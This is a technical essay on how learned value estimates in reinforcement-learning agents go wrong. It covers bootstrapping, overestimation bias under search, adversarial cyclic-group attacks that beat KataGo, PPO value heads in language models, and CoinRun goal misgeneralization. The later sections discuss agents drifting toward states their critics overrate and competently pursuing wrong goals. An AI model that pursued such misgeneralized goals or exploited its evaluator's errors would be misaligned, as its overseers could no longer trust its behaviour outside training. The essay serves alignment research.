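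Some remedies change the update. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) calls gradient TD and emphatic TD the two most important solutions for estimating the value of a fixed policy. Gradient TD follows the true gradient of a modified Bellman error. Emphatic TD reweights the updates to compensate for the mismatch between the data and the policy. Neither was common in deep reinforcement learning at the time of the Atari study.

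A simpler remedy penalises large weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a version by Lim and Lee (2024) that subtracts η times each weight from that weight's update. In the two-state example, the update becomes w ← w + α(0.8 − η)w, which shrinks w whenever η is between 0.8 and 10.8. The penalty works well here because the correct w is 0, but when true values are large, it pulls estimates away from them.

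Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a network layer to a standard average and spread, has had more practical influence. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) proved that, under suitable conditions, it can make off-policy bootstrapping converge without a target network. Their agent, PQN, also replaced the usual large store of past experience with data collected from many copies of the environment at once. It was competitive with more complicated methods and trained up to 50 times faster than a traditional DQN.

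A rough analogue in the two-state example is to rescale both states' features to the same size, so that both values equal w. The next state's estimate then no longer exceeds the current one just because its features are larger. Each update from state 1 to state 2 multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.99, so the value slowly falls to 0.

These results weaken any claim that bootstrapped values must diverge. A stable value head can still be wrong, though, if the dataset lacks the relevant transitions. If the robot's estimate has stayed at 8 for thousands of updates, runaway learning isn't the cause, but a missing transition may well be.

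### Whether bootstrapped values generalise worse

A value head that never diverges could still generalise badly because of how it learned. One way to study this is to measure interference, the effect that training on one state has on predictions for another. When the head learns that one kitchen is empty, interference is helpful if it lowers the estimate for a similar kitchen and harmful if it lowers the estimate for a room full of litter. The 2022 thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* points out that a network with no interference can't extrapolate at all, while one with a lot may still extrapolate wrongly.

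In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured interference by comparing gradients, the directions in which training on different examples would move the weights. They built a task comparable to ordinary image classification, in which an agent saw only an 8-by-8-pixel window of a picture. The agent could move the window to reveal more or guess which of ten classes the picture belonged to. The episode ended when it guessed correctly or after 20 steps.

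In classifiers, more interference went with a larger gap between training and test performance. In the value-based agents, this relationship was weakly negative, so low interference was more often a sign of memorisation. Bootstrapping can't be the whole explanation, because two ordinary regression tasks also showed a weak negative relationship when the researchers pooled all the training runs.

Their Atari experiments separated the causes better. Using recordings of an expert agent on three games, they trained networks on three kinds of fixed target: the recorded returns, the expert network's own values, and Bellman targets r + γQ, with Q taken from the expert network. With all three, training on one moment of a game also improved predictions for moments up to about ten steps away. When Q came from the network being trained, the benefit to neighbouring moments was less than a tenth as large.

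A Bellman target containing an accurate, fixed estimate of the next value trained the network about as well as direct regression did, which shows that the Bellman target isn't harmful in itself. The network did worse when the estimate inside the target was still being learned.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that bootstrapped errors often point in opposite directions in neighbouring states. Suppose there are no rewards, γ is 1, and a value head outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for six successive states. Every estimate is 1 below its target, so an update that raises them all improves them all. If the outputs are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 instead, the errors are the same size but alternate in sign, so moving all the values together improves only half of them. Training may then favour networks that treat neighbouring states separately. Longer targets eased the problem in Ms. Pac-Man, where the gradients for neighbouring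 states became more alike as the researchers moved from one-step bootstrapping towards complete returns.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical reason for a similar effect. Suppose the robot alternates forever between two rooms with no rewards, so both true values are 0. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If both estimates are 8, an update removes 1% of the error, as in the locked kitchen. If one estimate is 8 and the other is −8, their targets are −7.2 and 7.2, and an update removes 19% of the error. Training on complete returns would remove 10% in both cases.

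Bootstrapping therefore corrects errors faster when they differ sharply between successive states than when all the states share them. Lyle and colleagues show that each component of the error shrinks at a rate of 1 − γλᵢ, where λᵢ is close to 1 for patterns that barely change from one state to the next and negative for patterns that flip back and forth. (This λ is unrelated to the λ of the λ-return.) At γ = 0.99, the fastest possible component shrinks 199 times as fast as the slowest. In supervised learning, by contrast, networks usually learn broad patterns first and exceptions later. A network that spends its early training fitting bootstrapped targets that vary sharply between states may lose some of its ability to generalize between them.

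To test this, Lyle and colleagues measured how an update on each state changed the network's values for many others. An update to a table changes only one entry, while an update to a network with a single weight changes every value. DQN agents on Atari games with frequent rewards became more like tables as they trained, and by the end their updates affected other states less than an untrained network's did. In agents trained without rewards, whose targets had no such jagged parts, updates kept their effect on other states.

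They found a similar contrast on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. In agents with separate policy and value networks, the value network behaved more like a table than the policy network did, at least early in training. This fits their theory, but some of the difference might arise simply because a policy and a value function are different things to learn.

The researchers also tried distillation, which trains a fresh network to copy a finished one, so the fresh network never trains on the early bootstrapped targets. On Atari, networks that copied either the old network's values or its actions chose actions more consistently when they added noise to the images, and copying actions worked best. On ProcGen, copying the policies of PPO agents improved scores on unseen levels of several games, including Bigfish and Climber, but the gains varied a lot between games. These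 tests measured actions and scores, so they don't show that distillation made value estimates more accurate in unfamiliar states.

Bootstrapping also helps a value head generalise by joining separate pieces of experience. Suppose one recording shows the robot going from a cupboard to a hall and then to an empty room, while another starts in the hall and reaches a room full of litter. Regression on complete returns would give the cupboard a value of 0, because the only recording that began there earned nothing. Q-learning would connect the cupboard to the better route from the hall. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) found that methods based on supervised learning often failed at tasks that required this joining, even with plenty of data.

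The weak generalisation reported in the findings on interference would also explain scattered errors better than the robot's consistent attraction to kitchens. A value head that generalises weakly, like a table, should give unfamiliar kitchens somewhat arbitrary values. The robot's value head instead extends what it learned about training kitchens to a kitchen where it no longer applies. Training on complete returns would also teach it to value kitchens, because every training kitchen had litter.

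### Go networks trained on final results

Board games are a strong test because the reward and the transitions can both be exact. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, searches with the real rules. Its value network learns to predict the final result, so the target contains no bootstrapped estimate. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, also trains its main value output on final results, and it trains additional outputs such as the final score.

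In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to human amateurs.

Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a cyclic group, which is a connected group of stones that loops around some of the opponent's stones, and then slowly surround it. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the group. Human experts learned the strategy and used it unaided to beat KataGo, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

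David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has suggested that the network learned to count a group's empty neighbouring points by passing information along the chain of stones. This gives the right count on an ordinary chain. If the chain forms a loop, the information may come back to where it started, and the network may count the same points twice. If so, its method was accurate on almost every position in its training games but wrong for one rare shape.

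Bootstrapping can't explain this error, because the value target was the actual result of the game. Self-play could still hide the error. When both players are copies of a program that rates an endangered cyclic group as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the final results rarely contain the needed correction. Each result reflects only the game that was played, and self-play, like the robot's training building, left out the states that would have exposed the mistake.

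KataGo's developers responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The second defence alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the cyclic strategy.

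The failure of the transformer defence is some evidence against explanations that depend on one architecture. It also shows that adding examples of a known error may prevent that error only in positions close to those examples. For the robot, a few recorded visits to locked kitchens might correct the value of those kitchens but leave the value of a locked pantry too high.

AlphaZero's errors can also appear as disagreements between its policy and its value network. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports many positions in which the policy preferred one move but the value network rated the position after another move more highly. In some cases the policy played optimally even though the value function was inconsistent and generalised poorly.

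AlphaZero's policy and value outputs can contradict each other partly because they learn from different evidence. The policy learns to copy the moves that search selects, and search usually concentrates on a few promising moves. The value network learns mostly from the positions those moves reach, so it gets little training on the positions after rejected moves, which the policy can avoid. Grupen and colleagues changed AlphaZero's training to make the two outputs more consistent, which reduced policy-value contradictions by up to 76% and the value network's generalisation error by up to 50%.

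A value network can therefore be unreliable even without bootstrapping, and a good policy can hide the problem as long as the agent stays in familiar positions.

### Value heads in language models

Developers often train language models with PPO, which treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. A reward model or an automatic checker scores the finished answer, and a value head estimates that score from each unfinished answer. Because the two jobs look similar, developers commonly initialise the value head with the reward model's weights.

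Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* "Long-CoT" means long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They found that PPO's performance on tasks that use this reasoning collapsed as the model's answers became shorter, and traced the collapse to two problems with value estimation.

One problem was that the value network started with a reward model's weights, so its initial outputs reflected reward rather than value. A reward model learns to score complete answers, so it tends to give low scores to incomplete ones. Suppose a half-written proof has a 70% chance of ending correctly, and a correct proof earns 1. Its value should be 0.7, but a reward model may give it 0.1 because it doesn't yet prove anything. That score may be reasonable for the text so far, but it is far too low as a forecast, and the error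 distorts the advantages that PPO uses to update the policy.

The other problem came from bootstrapping. PPO usually blends rewards with value estimates using λ = 0.95. With no discounting, the final reward's direct weight in the value target for a token 100 steps earlier is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Almost all the rest of the target comes from the value head's own estimates. In an answer thousands of tokens long, the targets for early tokens contain almost no direct information about whether the answer was right, so the initial errors can persist.

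Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, addresses both problems. Before changing the policy, it trains the value head on complete returns from the fixed policy's answers. It then keeps λ = 1 for the value head, which removes bootstrapping from its targets, but still uses a lower λ for policy updates to limit noise. These changes substantially improved PPO's results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

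A follow-up, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), kept both changes and added several others, including a λ for the policy that depends on the answer's length. With this method, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored about 60 out of 100 on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. Without the initial training of the value head, the score fell to 11. Without the separate λ for the value head, it fell to 33. The target clearly mattered, since moving from bootstrapped estimates to complete returns recovered much of the performance, but skipping the value head's initial training, which left it with a reward model's initial weights, caused the larger loss.

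Other methods replace the value head with more direct measurements. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the value of a partial solution by having the model finish it several times and averaging the results. They found that PPO's learned value networks were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in mathematical reasoning. GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value head and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

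These replacements are practical for language models because a model can return to a half-written proof and try again as often as its developers can afford. A robot in a locked kitchen can't go back and try several continuations from the same state unless it has a simulator that includes the lock.

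## Does the agent seek out its own value errors?

An agent that chooses by estimated value ends up in overrated states more often than it would by choosing at random, even if it never looks for errors. When it picks the highest of several noisy estimates, it tends to pick one whose error is positive. Researchers call the result overestimation bias.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

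Suppose the robot stands in a hall with ten doors, and the room behind each has a true value of 5. The errors in the value head's estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between -1 and 1. Each room's error averages zero, but the robot goes to the room with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 5.82.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general formula. With n equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high on average by

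ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The formula follows from rescaling the errors to run from 0 to 1. The chance that all n of them fall below a number x is then xⁿ, so the largest error averages n/(n + 1). Converting back to the original scale gives 2ε × n/(n + 1) − ε, which simplifies to ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). With ε = 1, the bias is 0.33 for two actions, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred.

The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. It disappears if one action is so much better than the others that no error could change the ranking. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where few are.

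Their formula assumes independent errors, but the bias doesn't depend on that. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered m equally good actions whose estimates are right on average but not all correct. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For two actions with errors of 1 and −1, C is 1 and the highest estimate is too high by 1, which equals the bound.

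They also showed that generalisation alone can produce the errors. For each of ten actions, they fitted a curve to exact values at a handful of states, without bootstrapping, and left a different gap in the samples each time. The curves were wrong in the gaps, and at almost every state the highest of the ten was above the true value. A more flexible curve passed through every sample but was further off between them.

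The robot in the hall loses nothing by its choice, since all ten rooms are equally good. It would also lose nothing if the value head overrated every room by the same amount, because the ranking would stay the same. Errors do damage when they are larger in some rooms than in others. Suppose the robot can also return to a familiar room that its value head correctly rates at 5. The ten rooms behind the doors are now unfamiliar, with a true value of 3 and errors of up to 4 either way. Each estimate falls between −1 and 7, so it has a one in four chance of exceeding 5. The chance that at least one of the ten estimates exceeds 5 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The robot therefore nearly always leaves for an unfamiliar room, although all ten are worse than the familiar one.

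The errors in this example average zero in every room, but the agent strongly tends to go where the value head is least accurate, because it selects rooms by their estimated value.

Some agents favour unfamiliar states because their developers add a bonus to uncertain states, so that the agent will visit and learn about them. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this bonus from overestimation bias, which appears after the updates, in values that the agent treats as certain.

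### How the bias accumulates

Q-learning makes the same selection when it computes its training targets. The target for an action is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state, so the bias in that estimate, multiplied by γ, becomes part of the action's own estimate, and the next update can add more bias.

Suppose an agent trains in a sealed room with ten actions, all of which earn nothing and leave it in the room. Each value estimate misses its training target by up to 1 in either direction, and γ is 0.9. If the highest estimate is M, the target for every action is 0.9M, and taking the highest of the ten new estimates adds 0.82 on average. M settles where M = 0.9M + 0.82, at about 8.2, even if the reward head correctly outputs 0 throughout. At γ = 0.99, it settles at about 82.

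The 8.2 happens to be close to the cleaning robot's 8, but the two errors have different causes, because the robot never trained in a locked kitchen. Removing selection from the targets would correct the error in the sealed room but leave the kitchen's 8 unchanged.

Accumulated bias can also erase the differences in value that guide an agent to its goal. When the only reward is 1 at the end of a path, discounting makes the correct values fall with each step away from the goal. Overestimation raises the estimates at each step, which can cancel that decline. If every step adds the full bias c, Thrun and Schwartz expect learning to fail when the discount factor γ is greater than 1/(1 + c). With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is 0.067 and the threshold for γ is about 0.94. This is a worst case, since real paths include steps where one action is plainly best, and those steps add less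 bias.

In their experiments, a simulated robot had to learn to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. Even with the best method, the robot failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98 or higher. One of the less successful neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found the same bias in DQN on Atari games. They compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns its best policies collected. The estimates were consistently too high on the six games they show, even though the games were deterministic and so added no noise of their own. On two games with extreme overestimates, scores fell when the overestimation began.

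### Separating the choice from the estimate

The bias arises because the same errors affect both which action the agent picks and the value it assigns to that action. The winner's curse is a similar effect in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separates choosing an action from estimating its value by using two tables of values, A and B, each learned from separate experiences. To update A, the algorithm finds the action with the highest value in A for the next state, but uses B's value for that action. If B's errors are independent of A's, B's estimate for the chosen action is right on average.

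This can make the target too low. Suppose two actions have true values of 5 and 3, and A rates the worse one higher a quarter of the time. B's estimate for A's top-rated action then averages 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5, below the best action's value of 5. Van Hasselt proved that both tables still converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

For deep networks, van Hasselt and colleagues used the target network as the second estimator. Their method, Double DQN, produced estimates much closer to the true returns and scored better on several games. But the target network is an older copy of the main network, so the two share many errors.

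TD3, the actor-critic method whose actor learns to raise Q, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′))

If the robot rated each unfamiliar room by the lower of two independent critics' estimates, a room worth 3 would score above 5 only if both critics overrated it by more than 2. The chance of this happening for any one room would fall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16, and the chance that the robot leaves for one of the ten rooms would fall from 94% to 48%.

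Both remedies depend on the critics making different mistakes. Two critics trained in the same building both learned from data in which every kitchen had litter. If one outputs 8 for the locked kitchen and the other 7.5, taking the lower estimate changes very little.

### When no visit can correct the error

An agent that keeps learning from the world can lower an inflated estimate by visiting the overrated state. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it can't visit the state. Its training still estimates the value of actions missing from the dataset, favours those with the highest estimates, and uses those estimates as targets when learning the values of recorded actions.

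If the robot's recorded grips used forces of 2 to 4, nothing in the data contradicts a Q head that overrates a force of 9. Kim and Lee point out that giving some recorded steps more weight doesn't help, because it can't add actions missing from the data.

According to Kim and Lee, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ; Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) trains a generative network to imitate the actions recorded in each state, and the agent chooses only among actions that are likely under this network. The agent can still choose a force of 3.5, but not 9. This kind of error disappears if the data contain every state-action pair the policy uses, but in practice the match is only approximate. Kim and Lee note that the theoretical limit on such methods' error grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

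Conservative Q-learning, introduced by Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine in 2020, changes the values instead of restricting the actions. It adds a term to the usual value loss:

α × (average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the recorded actions)

Here α sets the strength of the term. Minimising the term lowers the estimate for a force of 9 and raises the estimates for forces in the data. If α is large enough, the critic's estimate of what the policy will earn is, on average, no higher than the true value.

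Neither method would necessarily keep the cleaning robot out of the locked kitchen. Both check whether the data contains an action in similar states. If the corridor outside looks like the corridors in the training building, going through a kitchen door is one of the most common actions in the data, even though it leads to an unfamiliar state.

### Adding search to one agent and removing it from another

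A planner compares far more options than an actor does, so it should be more exposed to overestimation. Chang and colleagues tested this with two similar agents. TD-MPC2 searches through its world model before each action. MR.Q learns a comparable model, but uses it only to help its network learn useful features, and acts directly from its policy. The researchers added TD-MPC2's three-step search to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and compared scores on 17 simulated robot tasks.

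Search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 tasks, including a drop of 757 points out of a possible 1,000 on a task in which a humanoid has to stand up. Search raised TD-MPC2's score on 12 tasks, including a gain of 234 points on the same humanoid task.

Model accuracy didn't explain the difference. Chang and colleagues compared the score that search assigned to a simulated sequence with the true discounted return. On the humanoid task, the average error was about 4 for MR.Q and about 41 for TD-MPC2. MR.Q was more accurate on 11 of the 17 tasks, yet search still hurt its performance.

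Value overestimation matched the results better. Choosing actions by search instead of with MR.Q's policy made its value head overestimate returns on nearly every task. Search helped on only one task, controlling a four-legged robot called Ant, which also had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2's estimates were less inflated overall, but they were too high on the five tasks where it did better without search.

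Chang and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch in training. Search picks the actions the agent records, but the value target uses the action the policy network would take next. When the two differ, training relies on values for actions the agent hasn't tried. Computing the targets with search would remove the mismatch, but with the default settings it would require a separate search for each of the 256 recorded steps in a training batch.

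The proposed solution, MRS.Q, is MR.Q with search and ten critics. Wherever the agent evaluates its policy's actions, it uses the lowest of the ten critics' estimates. It does this for both the training targets and the leaf value at the end of every simulated sequence, so an inflated leaf value is less likely to outweigh the rewards predicted along the way. The tests covered more than 50 tasks, with ten training runs per task. Scores for Gym, a set of simulated robots that includes Ant, are relative to TD3's. The others are fractions of 1,000 points.

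| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The clearest gain is on the humanoid with hands, the task set with the most joints to control. Even plain search helped MR.Q a little there. MRS.Q's leads over MR.Q without search on Gym and over TD-MPC2 on the humanoid without hands are both within the margin of error.

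MRS.Q also changed a few other settings, so the tests that changed one part at a time give better evidence about overestimation. Using two critics instead of ten lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands. Keeping the lowest estimate in the training targets but using the average during search lowered it by 0.33 and 0.19, which suggests that taking the lowest estimate helps during search as well as in training. Using the lowest of ten critics' estimates in TD-MPC2 raised its average score on all four sets, but by no more than 0.11.

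The same study gives a reason to doubt that a longer lookahead will let an accurate reward head override a bad leaf value. In the chain of states where only one action leads forward, suppose there are ten actions and the planner tries 1,000 random sequences. Even with a perfect model and perfect values, it has a 63% chance of finding a sequence that stays on the chain for three steps. For ten steps, the chance is about one in ten million. Planners use a learned policy to suggest better sequences, but the number of possibilities still grows rapidly with each extra step.

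### Errors that the planner leaves in place

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured TD-MPC2's overestimation by comparing the value head's estimates with the policy network's average return over 100 episodes. The error was 15% for a one-legged robot that had to stand, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid with hands. The errors on the harder tasks showed no sign of shrinking towards zero as training went on.

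Chang and colleagues found that the critic overestimated returns even when they compared its estimates with the returns of the agent as it actually behaved, with search. The critic learned from the planner's results, which are usually better than the policy network's, but this can't fully explain the overestimation.

Visiting a state should correct errors like these, but planning can prevent the visit, as a small example by Lin and colleagues shows. In a world of six states, two of which end the episode, the agent knows every reward but overrates one of the end states. When it starts on the left, it finds the best move by looking one step ahead and always gets a reward of 10. It never visits the overrated end state, so the estimate stays wrong. When it starts on the right, the same estimate leads it to the worse ending. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have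 visited the overrated state early and corrected the estimate.

The reward head's accuracy can help a value error persist. Near the reward of 10, correct reward predictions let the planner choose well despite the bad value estimate, so the agent doesn't encounter the evidence that the estimate is wrong. An agent that performs well in familiar states can therefore keep the error until it first faces a choice that the rewards within its planning range don't settle.

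Lin and colleagues address the mismatch by training the policy network to stay close to the actions the planner has taken, a change of fewer than ten lines of code. The value head then estimates the value of fewer untried actions, and its overestimates shrink considerably. On 14 movement tasks for the humanoid with hands, the average score more than doubled. They also report that TD-MPC2 had made exaggerated movements, consistent with its inflated value estimates, while the new agent moved more cautiously.

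In Chang and colleagues' tests, Lin and colleagues' method also doubled TD-MPC2's score on the humanoid with hands, from 0.22 to 0.44, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.51 on the humanoid without hands. Chang and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the actions that search selects change quickly during training, which makes them an unstable target for the policy to copy.

### How MuZero's policy keeps search on familiar ground

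MuZero has a partial safeguard in its search rule. At each point in the search, it tries the action with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the action's estimated value so far, P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the total number of tries across all actions, and N(a) is the number of tries for this action. The constant c is about 1.25. After 100 tries, an untested action with a probability of 1% gets a bonus of 0.125. If the search treated four actions as equally likely, the bonus would be 3.1, and the search would almost certainly have tried the action by then.

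He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined what this does in the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, the spacecraft game Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each. They ran every sequence of four or eight actions through the learned model, starting from states that the agents reached, and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The error tended to be larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to take.

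They then let the agents plan without the policy's guidance, treating all actions as equally likely. In Cart Pole, this search partly worked but did far worse than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. Planning with the policy's guidance beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was much smaller than with the true rules.

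To find out why guidance helped, He and colleagues measured prediction errors along the sequences that the search explored in Cart Pole. The guided search stayed closer to the policy's usual actions and had smaller errors. Besides saving time, the policy therefore seems to steer the search away from regions where the model is unreliable.

These planning tests don't measure errors in the value head, because He et al. replaced the leaf values with rewards from random simulated play so that the results would depend only on the learned model. They found the same kind of selection acting on a different component. A free search can exploit a false reward prediction just as it can exploit an inflated leaf value.

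The search can still reach an overrated state, because the bonus only controls how soon it tries an action. If the search tries the action and the value head returns a very high estimate, Q(a) rises and the search becomes more likely to choose that action again. The cleaning robot wouldn't have even this much protection, because its policy learned to enter kitchens.

### From a drift to a goal

These results support part of Byrnes's argument that a planner will tend to find the plans its critic overrates. The results come from simulated robots and simple games, but the mechanism only requires an agent to choose among options using imperfect value estimates. It should affect agents more when they have more options and the options are less familiar. A PPO agent with frozen weights is still the exception.

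A drift towards overrated states is still weaker than a goal. In the hall with ten doors, the robot's choice of room depends on where the largest positive error happens to be. If the robot were retrained from different initial weights, it would probably enter a different room. A single robot with frozen weights might return to the same worthless storeroom every day, which would look purposeful to anyone watching.

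Chang and colleagues provide a little evidence that the states that attract the agent change during training. They compared the actions an agent selected at intervals of 1,000 training steps, and the actions selected by search changed much more than those selected by the policy network. Search involves random sampling, which could account for some of the difference. None of these studies recorded which states the agents overrated or tested whether those states had anything in common.

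Selection will just as readily amplify a shared pattern, such as overrating kitchens. The consistency would then come from the training data, and the planner would only strengthen its effect on behaviour.

### What pessimism costs

When Thrun and Schwartz derived the formula for the bias, they also suggested training value networks to predict low values wherever data is sparse. They acknowledged that this would replace some overestimation with underestimation.

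The hall with ten doors illustrates this tradeoff. Suppose the robot rates each unfamiliar room by the lowest estimate from several independent critics, each of which can be too high or too low by up to 4. It leaves its familiar room, worth 5, only if some unfamiliar room appears to be worth more. The table shows the chance that it leaves.

| Number of critics | If unfamiliar rooms are worth 3 | If unfamiliar rooms are worth 6 |
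|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 48% | 99% |
| 5 | 1% | 63% |
| 10 | about 0.001% | 9% |

Using ten critics almost eliminates the bad choices, but it also makes the robot stay at home nine times in ten when every unfamiliar room is better than home. The robot then doesn't collect the experience that would show its estimates were too low.

Chang and colleagues measured milder drawbacks. On DeepMind Control, where rewards are frequent and episodes don't end early, MRS.Q scored 0.81, while the simpler MR.Q scored 0.84 without any search. Using twenty critics instead of ten made little difference on any of the four sets. Running ten critics and a search at every step also takes substantially more computation than MR.Q. But these benchmarks test agents on the tasks they trained on, so they may understate what an agent loses by avoiding anything new.

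Pessimism also protects least where the critics share an error. A robot whose ten critics all overestimate the value of entering the locked kitchen would still go in, but it would avoid storerooms and stairwells where their estimates happened to differ.

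## Do value heads learn coherent wrong goals?

The best evidence that a value head's errors can form a consistent pattern comes from CoinRun, where a critic learned to give high values to a landmark that had always been next to the reward. But the policy trained with that critic led the agent somewhere else, and the agent had no reward head to compare with the critic.

### A critic that ignores the coin

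*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep RL. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

In CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

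To find out what the critic had learned, they averaged its output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no significant difference at any stage.

The value should rise towards the end of a training level, because an agent there is about to earn 10, while an agent near the start may still die on the way. Discounting adds little to the rise, since at the study's γ of 0.999 a coin 100 steps away is still worth about 9. The critic makes its mistake at the end of a level with no coin there. If the agent has run past the coin and won't go back, the correct value is 0, but the critic's output is about as high as it would be with a coin beside the wall. The robot's 8 for a kitchen without litter is the same kind of error.

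Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels most influenced the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This evidence is weaker, because the maps sometimes highlighted enemies and buzzsaws too, and the coin may still have had some influence.

Independent random errors wouldn't produce a peak at the same landmark, so the critic's errors have a pattern. The pattern could be either a goal or a bad forecast. The wall had preceded a reward of 10 in every training level, so a forecaster could reasonably have learned to predict reward from it. The images showed that the coin was missing, but nothing in training had shown that a missing coin mattered.

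### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues then let the agent walk through the end wall. It reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. An actor seeking the states that the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

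This difference probably comes from how PPO trains the actor. In training, the critic's values rose towards the right, so moves to the right tended to have positive advantages. The episode ended at the coin, so no update taught the actor to stop at the wall. "Move right" and "get to the wall" both fit every training level, and the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value getting to the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

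This is the clearest experimental support for the view that the goal is encoded in the policy, but it applies to PPO, whose actor doesn't use the critic to pick actions. A planner that used the same critic for its leaf values would probably stay at the wall because of the critic's mistake.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if a planner's learned reward model has a systematic bias, a more accurate world model lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. The same reasoning applies to a biased leaf value, so better planning wouldn't help an agent that has one.

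In the CoinRun agents, the actor and critic were separate heads on one image network, so they shared most of their processing but still learned different proxies. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Garcin, McInroe and colleagues gave each its own network. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, and measured how much information each network's internal representation carried. The table gives the change relative to a shared network.

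| Information in the representation | Actor's own network | Critic's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the split with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor's decision depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the critic has to predict all future rewards, which also depend on how many parts are left. Details specific to a level are therefore more useful to a critic, which may make it more likely to rely on landmarks that are uninformative in other levels. Garcin and colleagues didn't test whether either network had learned a wrong goal.

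They found that a separate critic influences which experience the agent collects, because it tends to bias policy updates towards behaviour that makes the critic's own training loss easier to reduce. So a critic can shape a policy even if the policy doesn't learn the critic's ranking of states.

### Coins in 2% of levels

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it far less often in the test levels. They ran past it even less often when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

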